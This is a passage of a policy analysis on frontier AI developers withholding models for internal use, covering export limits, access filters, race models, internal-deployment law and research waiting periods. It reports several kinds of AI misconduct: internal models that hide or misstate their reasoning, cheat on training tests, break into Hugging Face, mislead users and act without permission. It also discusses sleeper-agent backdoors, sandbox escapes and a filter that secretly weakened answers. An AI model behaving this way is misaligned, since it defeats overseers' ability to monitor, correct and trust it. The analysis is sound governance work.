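| June order | Lost Fable 5 sales and had to build a new filter | Switched models, rebuilt tools and later had more requests blocked | Learned that Washington could cut off its companies within hours |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Delayed most sales by 13 days | Waited, unless on the approved list | Had little say in who was on the list |
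| Unpublished framework | Can't plan a launch if it hasn't read the rules | May wait longer for new models | Can't tell whether its government may test them first |
| Project Glasswing | Gives up sales of its least restricted model | Has a weaker tool for security work | Depends on invitations and on US approval |

A developer that restricts its own model has to weigh the sales it loses. A government bears neither the lost sales nor the customers' losses, so it has less reason to keep a restriction short. It also takes the blame if an attacker uses a model it allowed, which gives it a strong reason to be cautious. Neither the developer nor the government has to consider what foreign users lose.

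In June, other countries lost little at first because they could still use Opus 4.8 and everything else on sale. The larger effect was on trust. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Ban Sparks Global Concern* reports renewed calls for "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a foreign government can't switch off. Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while keeping Britain from using the best American models.

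An excluded country could train its own model, but staying near the frontier would cost far more than a single training run. Using an open-weight model is cheaper, and nobody can take the model away once it has been downloaded. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the risk consultancy RANE warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that US limits could help Chinese developers win foreign markets. The limits haven't lasted long enough to test this, and customers who fear losing access to American models may also hesitate to depend on Chinese ones.

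Developers also exclude countries, as Anthropic does with China, but the fraudulent accounts described earlier show that some buyers evade the exclusion. The June order affected law-abiding users in friendly countries much more than it affected these buyers, who already knew how to hide their location.

Foreign governments may also lose the chance to check models before their citizens use them. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Conner says it is unclear whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

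## Is a powerful model safer if only its developer can use it?

Whether a powerful model is safer if only its developer can use it depends on what makes that model dangerous. Restricting access to the developer stops outsiders from misusing the model, but it protects much less against a model that misbehaves on its own. It also makes it harder for outsiders to check the model and its users.

### The case for restriction

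A developer can vet its staff but not the public. If one person in a million would use an AI model to attempt mass murder, 100 million users would include about 100 such people. A company with 5,000 employees would have a 0.5% chance of employing even one, and it could watch what its employees did.

Safeguards reduce the public risk but don't remove it, as Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 showed. Stricter filters also block more legitimate science. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons. A developer that keeps its model private doesn't have to make this trade-off.

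Withholding a model is also easier to reverse than releasing it. A developer can release a withheld model later, but it can't take back instructions that a user has already copied.

Defenders can use the delay to fix flaws, as Anthropic intended with Project Glasswing. AI Frontiers calls this time an "adaptation buffer". Withholding a model may also lengthen the buffer, because rivals can't distil it and publish the copied abilities as open weights, whose safeguards anyone could remove.

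These arguments are strongest for a model that has a dangerous ability and obeys any user, because its safety depends mostly on who uses it.

### What employees told Axios

In November 2026, Mills reported that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new models at all. Some thought researchers could solve the control problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training.

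Their fears came from two developments. First, more capable models get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but according to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully".

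These fears are about control, so they are a better argument for halting training than for restricting a model to internal use. A model that hides its reasoning from customers can also hide it from employees. Unreleased models had already broken into Hugging Face, which showed that internal use can harm outsiders.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It added that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's reply addresses the employees' fears more directly, since slower releases alone wouldn't restrict what a model does inside the company. But neither company named a test result that would make it stop using a model internally.

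There are reasons to discount the employees' alarm. Two months before the Axios report, Lambert argued in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) that the competitive culture around the frontier companies amplifies any worry about AI. He recalled that the main dangers debated in 2023 and 2024 had not arrived when expected, and that staff at both companies had been very anxious a year earlier. This is a fair objection to the employees' forecasts, but a weaker one to specific observations, such as misleading reasoning, which the companies could confirm or refute by publishing examples.

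### If the public can't use it, should it build the next model?

Patel argues that if a developer doesn't trust a model with the public, it shouldn't use that model to build a successor. He compares doing so to leaving a dog at home with a baby because the dog is too dangerous for the park. He considers building a successor the riskiest use of a model because a fault could pass into a more capable one. He also claims that the problems a developer must solve before public release are a "subset" of those it must solve before trusting a model to build a successor.

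For example, if a developer's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he doubts they would catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data. The agents might also leave hidden ways out of the sandboxes, the sealed environments where the developer tests its models.

Misuse by strangers is a counterexample to the subset claim. A model that always does exactly what its user wants would help a terrorist if it were on public sale, but a developer with trustworthy staff could use it safely because nobody there would ask for a weapon. Monitoring public use also requires recognising dangerous requests disguised as ordinary chemistry, while monitoring internal use requires noticing when an agent departs from its assigned task, which the developer can make easier by limiting what the agent can access.

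Risk also depends on the number of attempts. If a monitor misses 1% of dangerous attempts and the public makes 10,000 a year, about 100 will succeed. If one rogue employee makes the only attempt inside the company, it has a 1% chance of succeeding. But if the model itself is the adversary, thousands of agents working all day could make as many attempts as the public would, so a monitor too weak for public release would also be too weak for internal use.

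So Patel's claim is false as a general rule, but it holds for some of the reasons a developer might withhold a model.

| Reason for withholding | Does it also count against internal use? |
|---|---|
| Strangers could use the model for weapons or hacking | Only as far as staff or thieves might do the same |
| The model misleads its users or acts without permission | Yes, and more so if it works on its successor |
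| Monitors can't follow what the model is doing | Yes, if the model might act against its instructions |
| Rivals could copy the model | No |

Mythos Preview's hacking ability mainly raised the risk of misuse by outsiders, so Anthropic could withhold the model from the public and let staff use it without contradicting itself. But Anthropic held a 24-hour review before giving staff access, which shows that it also worried about its own systems. Patel's argument applies fully to the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because an agent that misleads users and acts without permission could misreport an experiment or alter a training run. It also applies to the fears that employees described to Mills.

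Patel wants the public to use a model for a period before it may help build its successor. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found the essay persuasive overall but was less convinced that a trouble-free release would be strong evidence that a model is safe for that work. One reason for doubt is that Patel would let public models refuse to do frontier AI research, so the public would never see the model do the work that worries him most. A release could still expose common faults, such as lying about finished tasks, because customers give a model a wider range of work than staff do.

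### Theft, missed faults and unchecked power

A foreign government that wants to reach the frontier has to steal an internal model, because by the time a model goes on sale the developer may have a better one. AI Frontiers described a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, in which the first level deters hobbyists and the fifth should stop the world's best attackers. In its 2025 documentation for Gemini 2.5, Google claimed only the second level. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned about the design of its models. In 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

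Withholding a model lowers the risk of theft in some ways and raises it in others. The developer can keep the weights on fewer computers and doesn't have to share them with cloud partners. But a thief has more to gain from a model that nobody can buy. Security is also expensive and slows research, so AI Frontiers expects a company in a close race to spend too little on it.

An intruder might tamper with a model instead of copying it. Researchers showed in 2024 that a "sleeper agent" model can pass safety tests and misbehave only when its input contains a chosen trigger. If a developer used such a model to build the next one, the new model could inherit the fault.

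When more people use a model, more people also look for its faults. Amazon's researchers, not Anthropic's, found the weakness that led to the June export order. This is only limited evidence for the value of outside scrutiny, because the weakness was in filters that exist mainly to protect the public. Stronger evidence would be a fault in the model's own behaviour that customers found after staff had missed it.

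Patel also warns that power could become concentrated inside the leading company. Someone who wants to abuse power usually needs the help of many people, some of whom may refuse or report it. AI agents that follow every instruction would remove this check. If no outsider has comparable agents, competitors, journalists and regulators may fail to notice the abuse or be unable to respond.

There is no public evidence that a developer has used a private model in this way. The danger would grow with the gap and would be smaller if several developers had equally strong models and could check one another. Releasing the model would reduce the danger but not remove it, because the developer would still have far more chips than its customers. Anthropic's own staff already account for a growing share of Claude's use. A leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness, cited by Patel in a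 passage that AdamYedidia quotes, put that share at about a third, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026.

### What outside researchers and auditors lose

People outside the companies that develop frontier models do much of the work on AI safety. If they have weaker models than the staff they are checking, they will work more slowly, and the gap in speed will grow as models do more of the research. This is the main argument for giving selected outsiders the same access as insiders.

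Researchers need two kinds of access. A strong model without filters that get in the way is enough to speed up their own work. Studying a model requires more, such as permission to train it further, examine its internal activity, or write the beginning of its answer and see how it continues. A developer could provide the first kind of access and still leave auditors unable to find a hidden fault.

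Fable 5's filters restricted both kinds. One filter targeted requests about developing frontier models, including pretraining systems and chip design. Willison (2026) quoted the original policy, in which Anthropic said it would "limit Claude’s effectiveness" on such requests because recent models could speed up their own development. Without telling the user, Anthropic planned to alter some requests and steer the model's internal activity so that it would still answer but help less.

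For a safety researcher, a secretly weakened answer is worse than a refusal. Someone testing whether Fable 5 could design a training method might have concluded that it couldn't, when in fact a filter had weakened its answers. After a strong public reaction, Anthropic reversed the policy of secretly weakening answers within 48 hours. Dent (2026) reported the change on June 11 in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Flagged requests now go visibly to Opus 4.8.

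The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had estimated the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those few organisations might be affected far more than the average suggests. If they made up 0.1% of customers and each used the model as much as the average customer, the filter would affect about 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). They probably use it more than average, which would lower the percentage.

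*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* considers it legitimate for Anthropic to stop others from using its best models to build frontier models, even if the motive is partly competitive. It accepts that the cybersecurity and biology filters are within Anthropic's rights but calls the research filter the damaging one. That filter is hard to justify as a safety measure when it blocks someone studying a tiny model, since such work does little to help a frontier competitor.

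Researchers' experience in mid-2026 was mixed. Some were blocked when they mentioned unusual model designs, and some who tested ways of controlling AI found the cybersecurity filters a serious obstacle. One researcher ran about two million tokens of work on the internals of small models without being blocked. These are anecdotes from people who chose to report them, so they don't show how often the filters stop useful research.

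Evaluators' access also differed. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards to test before release. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, had no access to a version of Fable 5 without its strict AI research filters. A METR employee wrote that always working under those filters would badly hurt the group's ability to measure how well models do AI research, but METR hadn't said publicly whether it had to. Outsiders need to know which version evaluators tested, because a reassuring result from a filtered model is weak evidence about the version that staff use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for giving evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

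Developers have a reasonable security objection to giving outsiders access. Every extra person with access might leak secrets or lose control of an account, and anyone allowed to train the model further could remove its safeguards. If a company with 2,000 employees using the model adds 400 outsiders who are equally careful, the risk from people with access rises by 20%. If each outsider is five times as likely as an employee to cause a leak, that risk doubles.

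The developer can reduce this risk by running the model on its own servers and recording what outsiders do with it. It will want similar protections against dishonest employees anyway, so letting in a few researchers should become easier. Better security wouldn't have got a safety group into Project Glasswing, though, because Anthropic and the government chose members on other grounds.

### A model of racing and caution

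A developer that withholds a model may keep its lead longer, which gives it more time to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to work out how much care a leader would take.

Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions compared with what it gains from capability.

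Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's caution depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. To win, the second team would have to set its safety at least Δ below the leader's. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to it, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The leader can be as safe as it likes up to the point where these are equal, which gives

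leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

When enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6 and the risk drops to 40%. A lead at least as large as the enmity level allows complete safety.

The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
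|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in all these cases except when skill matters much more than skimping on safety and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

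Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. This suggests that secrecy could have a benefit unrelated to misuse, since rivals may take fewer risks if they don't know how good the leader's private model is. A developer that withholds a model but announces its scores, as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon, would lose this benefit. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. They also find that when both enmity and µ are low, a race in which teams know each other's capabilities can be safer than one in which they know only their own.

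The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, all teams agree on how dangerous a given safety level is, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The most optimistic team may then take the greatest risk without realising it. The model also assumes that the leader can use its lead only to improve safety, whereas a real developer can use a private AI model to speed up its research and extend its lead.

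### Spending a lead on safety or on speed

A developer three months ahead could spend those months on testing and still be level with its closest rival. It could also use them to get four months ahead and put off the testing. The second plan works only if the developer eventually stops to test, and by then its models will be more dangerous. Yet waiting can look better every month, because a larger lead would leave more time for testing.

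*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a similar position. It analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

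Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. The most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Each step a player was ahead lowered the odds by about a quarter if both players had just chosen Safe. If the leader had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead did not lower the odds and may have raised them.

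The evidence is tentative because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their preregistered hypotheses failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The effect of a lead was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first moves. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on other people.

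In 2026, Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview and later delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI paused some of its training in July and later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict little caution from companies so closely matched, so these decisions count against its bleakest results. But OpenAI's pause was a response to an accident, a security breach by its own agents, rather than a planned use of a lead.

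Both companies also used their private models to speed up research and product development. If Anthropic's models improve at 1.9 times their earlier pace, as METR estimated, then by a rough calculation the company gains about 47 extra weeks of progress a year, measured at the earlier pace (0.9 × 52). Even if the pretraining delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, Anthropic would have lost about 11 of these weeks (1.9 × 6), or roughly a quarter of the gain. The actual loss was smaller because other research continued.

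Governments can add to the pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival country. It also predicts that racing would encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate such a decision.

Caution might spread the way risk-taking does, since players in the experiment were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it. When Anthropic's chief executive committed the company in September to letting outside evaluators work inside it, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, according to *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026). But agreeing in public is easy. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI and Google also slowed down while Anthropic delays its next model, because they would be giving up a chance to overtake it.

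## Which rules would change developers' incentives?

Most laws on frontier AI impose their heaviest duties when a developer releases a model to the public. A developer that keeps the model for its own staff avoids some of those duties, which gives it one more reason to withhold the model. To change this incentive, a rule would have to cover internal use as strictly as release, or attach a condition to internal use that makes withholding less attractive.

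### What current law requires for internal use

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared how several laws treat a model that only the developer's staff can use. The EU's AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use", which they read as including internal deployment. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but in their view that exemption shouldn't cover a model that speeds up commercial development. These boundaries were still untested when they wrote.

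California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mention internal use explicitly, in nearly identical terms.

| Law | Duties for internal use | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The regulator can request more documents |
| California SB 53 | Explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Protection for whistleblowers |
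| New York RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Developers must register and renew every two years |

The EU, California and New York all require the fullest disclosure only when a developer releases a model. The EU's code calls for a detailed report on a model's abilities when the developer puts it on the market. For a model used only internally, the regulator mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. California and New York also tie their public transparency reports to release.

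The New York law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, take effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If those audits cover internal use, auditors could check developers' claims, which California and New York have to take on trust.

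### Where internal models escape the rules

California and New York require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. A developer can therefore decide for itself when its experiments with a model count as extensive use.

Assessments also go out of date. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a model in January and changes it every day in February, training it on new data and connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable. But if the company considers each change too small to report, the state learns nothing until the next quarterly summary.

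The hardest problem is that a regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists. After a public release, users, researchers and competitors produce information about the model. Internal use produces almost none unless something goes wrong or an employee speaks up. A 2025 federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let officials request a developer's code, training data and weights. But its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could run a powerful internal system for years without officials finding out.

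One remedy is to start the duties when a model does certain kinds of work, such as operating sensitive infrastructure. This targets the right models but relies on developers to report truthfully what their models do. The rules could instead limit how much computing power a developer may use to run a model before complying. That would be easier to check, though it could catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Kwon and Casper also suggest barring a developer from releasing models until its internal use complies. This penalty would hurt a company that depends on new releases, but would matter much less to one that already keeps its best models private.

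### What developers could disclose

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed that developers report four kinds of information about internal models:

- Capabilities: how the models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of computing power they use.
- Usage: which tasks they do, how long they work without human guidance, and how many changes to the training system a human expert reviews.
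- Safety measures: how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if a model can fool the monitors.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it responds to bad behaviour.

Developers would report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever came first. They would publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. If a company can't report everything, Charnock and colleagues would prioritize four items, including how internal models differ from public ones. Information on those differences would help fill the largest gap in the evidence on capability concentration.

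The reporting trigger for significant changes matters because private use can begin and spread quickly. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before any partner did, and a quarterly report could have missed most of that period.

Disclosure could also make a race worse. If a company revealed that it had moved many of its chips to internal research, rivals might do the same, so Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures confidential. They also admit that outsiders can't easily verify a report. As a partial answer, they cite a METR assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models.

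### A wait before a model can help build the next one

The waiting period Amodei proposed in November 2026 would cover only significantly more capable models, and a qualified agency could extend it beyond the initial 60 to 90 days. During the wait, a developer could sell the new model and keep using older ones for research.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies to each new model that advances the frontier, but staff can still use the model for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure to keep investors happy and keep up with competitors.

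Simple arithmetic shows why a company might want a long wait for everyone and a short one for itself. Suppose a new model arrives every T days and makes research g times as fast as the previous model did. If staff have to use the previous model for the first w days, then

share of research speed lost = (w / T) × (1 − 1/g).

The table assumes a new model every 90 days and uses 75 days as the middle of Amodei's range.

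| Effect of each new model on research speed | Loss from a 14-day wait | Loss from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 3% | 17% |
| Twice as fast | 8% | 42% |

If every developer waits 75 days, they all slow down, but their order need not change and nobody loses sales to a rival that didn't wait. If only one developer waits, it falls behind an otherwise equal rival by two to five months' worth of progress a year. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader that waited alone could lose its place. With a 14-day wait, it would fall behind by between 11 days' and four weeks' worth of progress a year, which a company might accept voluntarily.

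A universal wait affects developers unequally. The developer whose models speed up research the most also loses the most by waiting, so the rule weakens the feedback loop that could let a leading developer widen its lead.

The wait slows research more when models arrive more often. If a new one came every 45 days, staff under a 75-day wait would always be using a model one or two generations old. They would lose 31% of their research speed even if each generation increased that speed by only 25%. Amodei has this effect in mind when he calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

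### How much time a wait would buy

Slower research also delays the next model, which delays the one after it, and the formula leaves this out. Two analyses include this effect by using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

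Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These results agree with Gould and Bostock's, but that is weak confirmation because both come from the same forecasting model. Lifland also makes the generous assumption that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

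In September, Amodei (2026) hoped in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down could give safety work "even an extra year or two". A 60- to 90-day wait alone would fall well short of that.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control, six waits would add up to 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. For anyone who shares that view of the danger, losing ground by waiting alone is no excuse to continue, but a company that believes it can build AI safely, as Anthropic does, would lose influence over how others build it by falling behind.

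### Anthropic's other delays

Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if its security and safety work wasn't ready. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more.

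*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because a product that arrives six weeks late loses sales, but research continues in the meantime and the delayed training run can use whatever the researchers discover.

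Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, which could widen the gap between internal and public models. The pause may protect the public, but a 14-day research wait does little to help customers who can't get the model.

The same day, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Its leaders called for shared limits on AI capability, but Parekh points out that they proposed no waiting period or enforcement.

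Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning it announced the slowdown, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react if a rival took the lead.

### How a developer could evade a wait

A developer could split one large improvement into many small ones and say that none was significant. To prevent this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. Once any version is substantially more capable than that model, the rule would cover the whole family. The wait would start when the developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. The auditor could use it to tell whether the developer later swaps in a different version.

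The exception for safety work is another way around the rule. An agent that builds better tests for deception may produce software that also speeds up capability research. A fingerprint can't show how staff use the results, so someone would have to inspect that.

California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, would put a wait into law from April 2027. It would also cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may spend on frontier research. The bill leaves both numbers blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support it and advised one of its sponsors, but they found several loopholes:

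- The rules exempt models trained with less than 10^25 operations. Better algorithms could soon make a new model below that limit as useful for research as the larger, older models the rules allow.
- A start-up could use a developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results could find their way back to the developer.
- Each developer may choose how to measure its computing power, so it can pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.

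The cap could also favour companies that already have many customers. Under a 40% cap, for example, a company that uses 60% of its chips to serve customers would already comply, while a well-funded challenger with no product would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out. The bill exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion a year on frontier research, which protects small start-ups but not a challenger large enough to threaten the leaders.

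### Requiring public release during the wait

Patel's version of the wait would require a developer to make a model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor, though the developer could first take time to add safeguards.

This would affect the decision to release more than an ordinary wait would. In the earlier hypothetical example, releasing a model left the developer $1 billion worse off, mostly because its researchers needed the chips. Under Patel's rule, the researchers couldn't use a model that the developer withheld. If their use of it were worth more than $1 billion, the developer would do better to release it. Internal research, now the main reason for secrecy, would become a reason to release, and that reason should get stronger as AI gets better at research.

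The rule would have had a large effect in 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, so the rule would have barred its researchers from using Mythos-class models to build successors until September 7. Staff actually had Mythos Preview 28 weeks before that, from February 24. Customers already had Fable 5.1 by September 7, although Anthropic might have taken longer to develop it without the stronger models.

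A developer could technically comply by charging a prohibitive price or admitting only a few users a day. The rule would need to set a maximum price, a minimum capacity and a limit on how far the public version may differ from the internal one. The last limit is the hardest to set, because a public version that refuses most difficult requests would reveal little about the model that staff use. Stricter standards would also put more pressure on a developer to release a dangerous model so that its research could continue.

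### Comparing the alternatives

Other proposals would work through inspection, approval or access. The table compares their likely effects with those of a waiting period.

| Rule | Gap it narrows | Who bears most of the cost | Could it entrench the leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period for all frontier developers | Leading against rival developer | Developers whose research gains most from AI | Unlikely if it exempts small developers |
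| Public release during the wait | Internal against public | The leader, which loses its private head start | Unlikely |
| Embedded evaluators | Only the gap in knowledge between developers and outsiders | Developers, which give up some secrecy | Somewhat, if small developers must host them too |
| White House Accord | The same gap in knowledge, slightly | The six companies that signed | Possibly, if it delays stricter rules |
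| Government approval before release | None, and it may widen the gap between internal and public models | Developers and waiting customers | Yes, if approval is slow or the criteria are secret |
| Guaranteed access for researchers | Internal against public, for those researchers | Whoever pays for the chips | Unlikely |
| Competition law | Leading against rival developer | Companies with market power | Unlikely, though it can obstruct safety agreements |

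### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly the same access as an employee. In Amodei's plan, they check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both training and finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Their access could answer the objection that nobody can verify a developer's reports, and they could also check whether the developer observes a waiting period.

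Outsiders with this kind of access have uncovered problems. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR employee who spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose large fines, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could send them away. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would be tempted to apply and might hesitate to offend a future employer. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts the firm audited before both collapsed.

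Anthropic's proposals for legislation address part of Karpf's objection. The Decoder reports that evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and that a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. A legal right of access and public funding would address more of the objection. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after evaluating it might also help, but could make skilled evaluators harder to recruit.

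### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding".

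Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed under the Accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An audit might embarrass a careless company, but without a legal penalty, a company that expects to gain a lot by breaking its promise still has a reason to do so.

Congress has considered stricter rules. A July proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Depending on its wording, that could have ended the quarterly reports on internal use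 that California already receives.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that members had put forward three major proposals by early December, none of which would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. If approval covered only release, it would make a model harder to sell but no harder to use privately.

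The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would do more about private use. It would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability wouldn't depend on whether a model had been released, so it would cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. It would change incentives most if damages were large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Damages that large could bankrupt a small developer, which might need insurance that a leading developer could do without.

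Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training as well as releases, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. This power would remove the advantage of keeping a model private, but it could favour the companies that already have strong models, because a newcomer would need permission to catch up. Firm deadlines and published criteria would reduce that risk. The June order against Anthropic and the unpublished federal review framework had neither.

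### Access for researchers and competition law

A law could entitle vetted researchers to use the same models as a developer's staff, on the developer's own servers. This would narrow the gap in access for the people best placed to check the models, without releasing the models to everyone. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent evaluators to have enough funding and access to frontier models.

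The right would be of little use without computing power. Giving each of 500 researchers as much use of AI agents as the median OpenAI researcher had in October would cost about $275 million a year at list prices. The true cost to developers would be lower, and several could share it. A small developer would need an exemption or a public subsidy. The law would also have to stop developers from choosing only friendly researchers, perhaps by having an independent body select the researchers.

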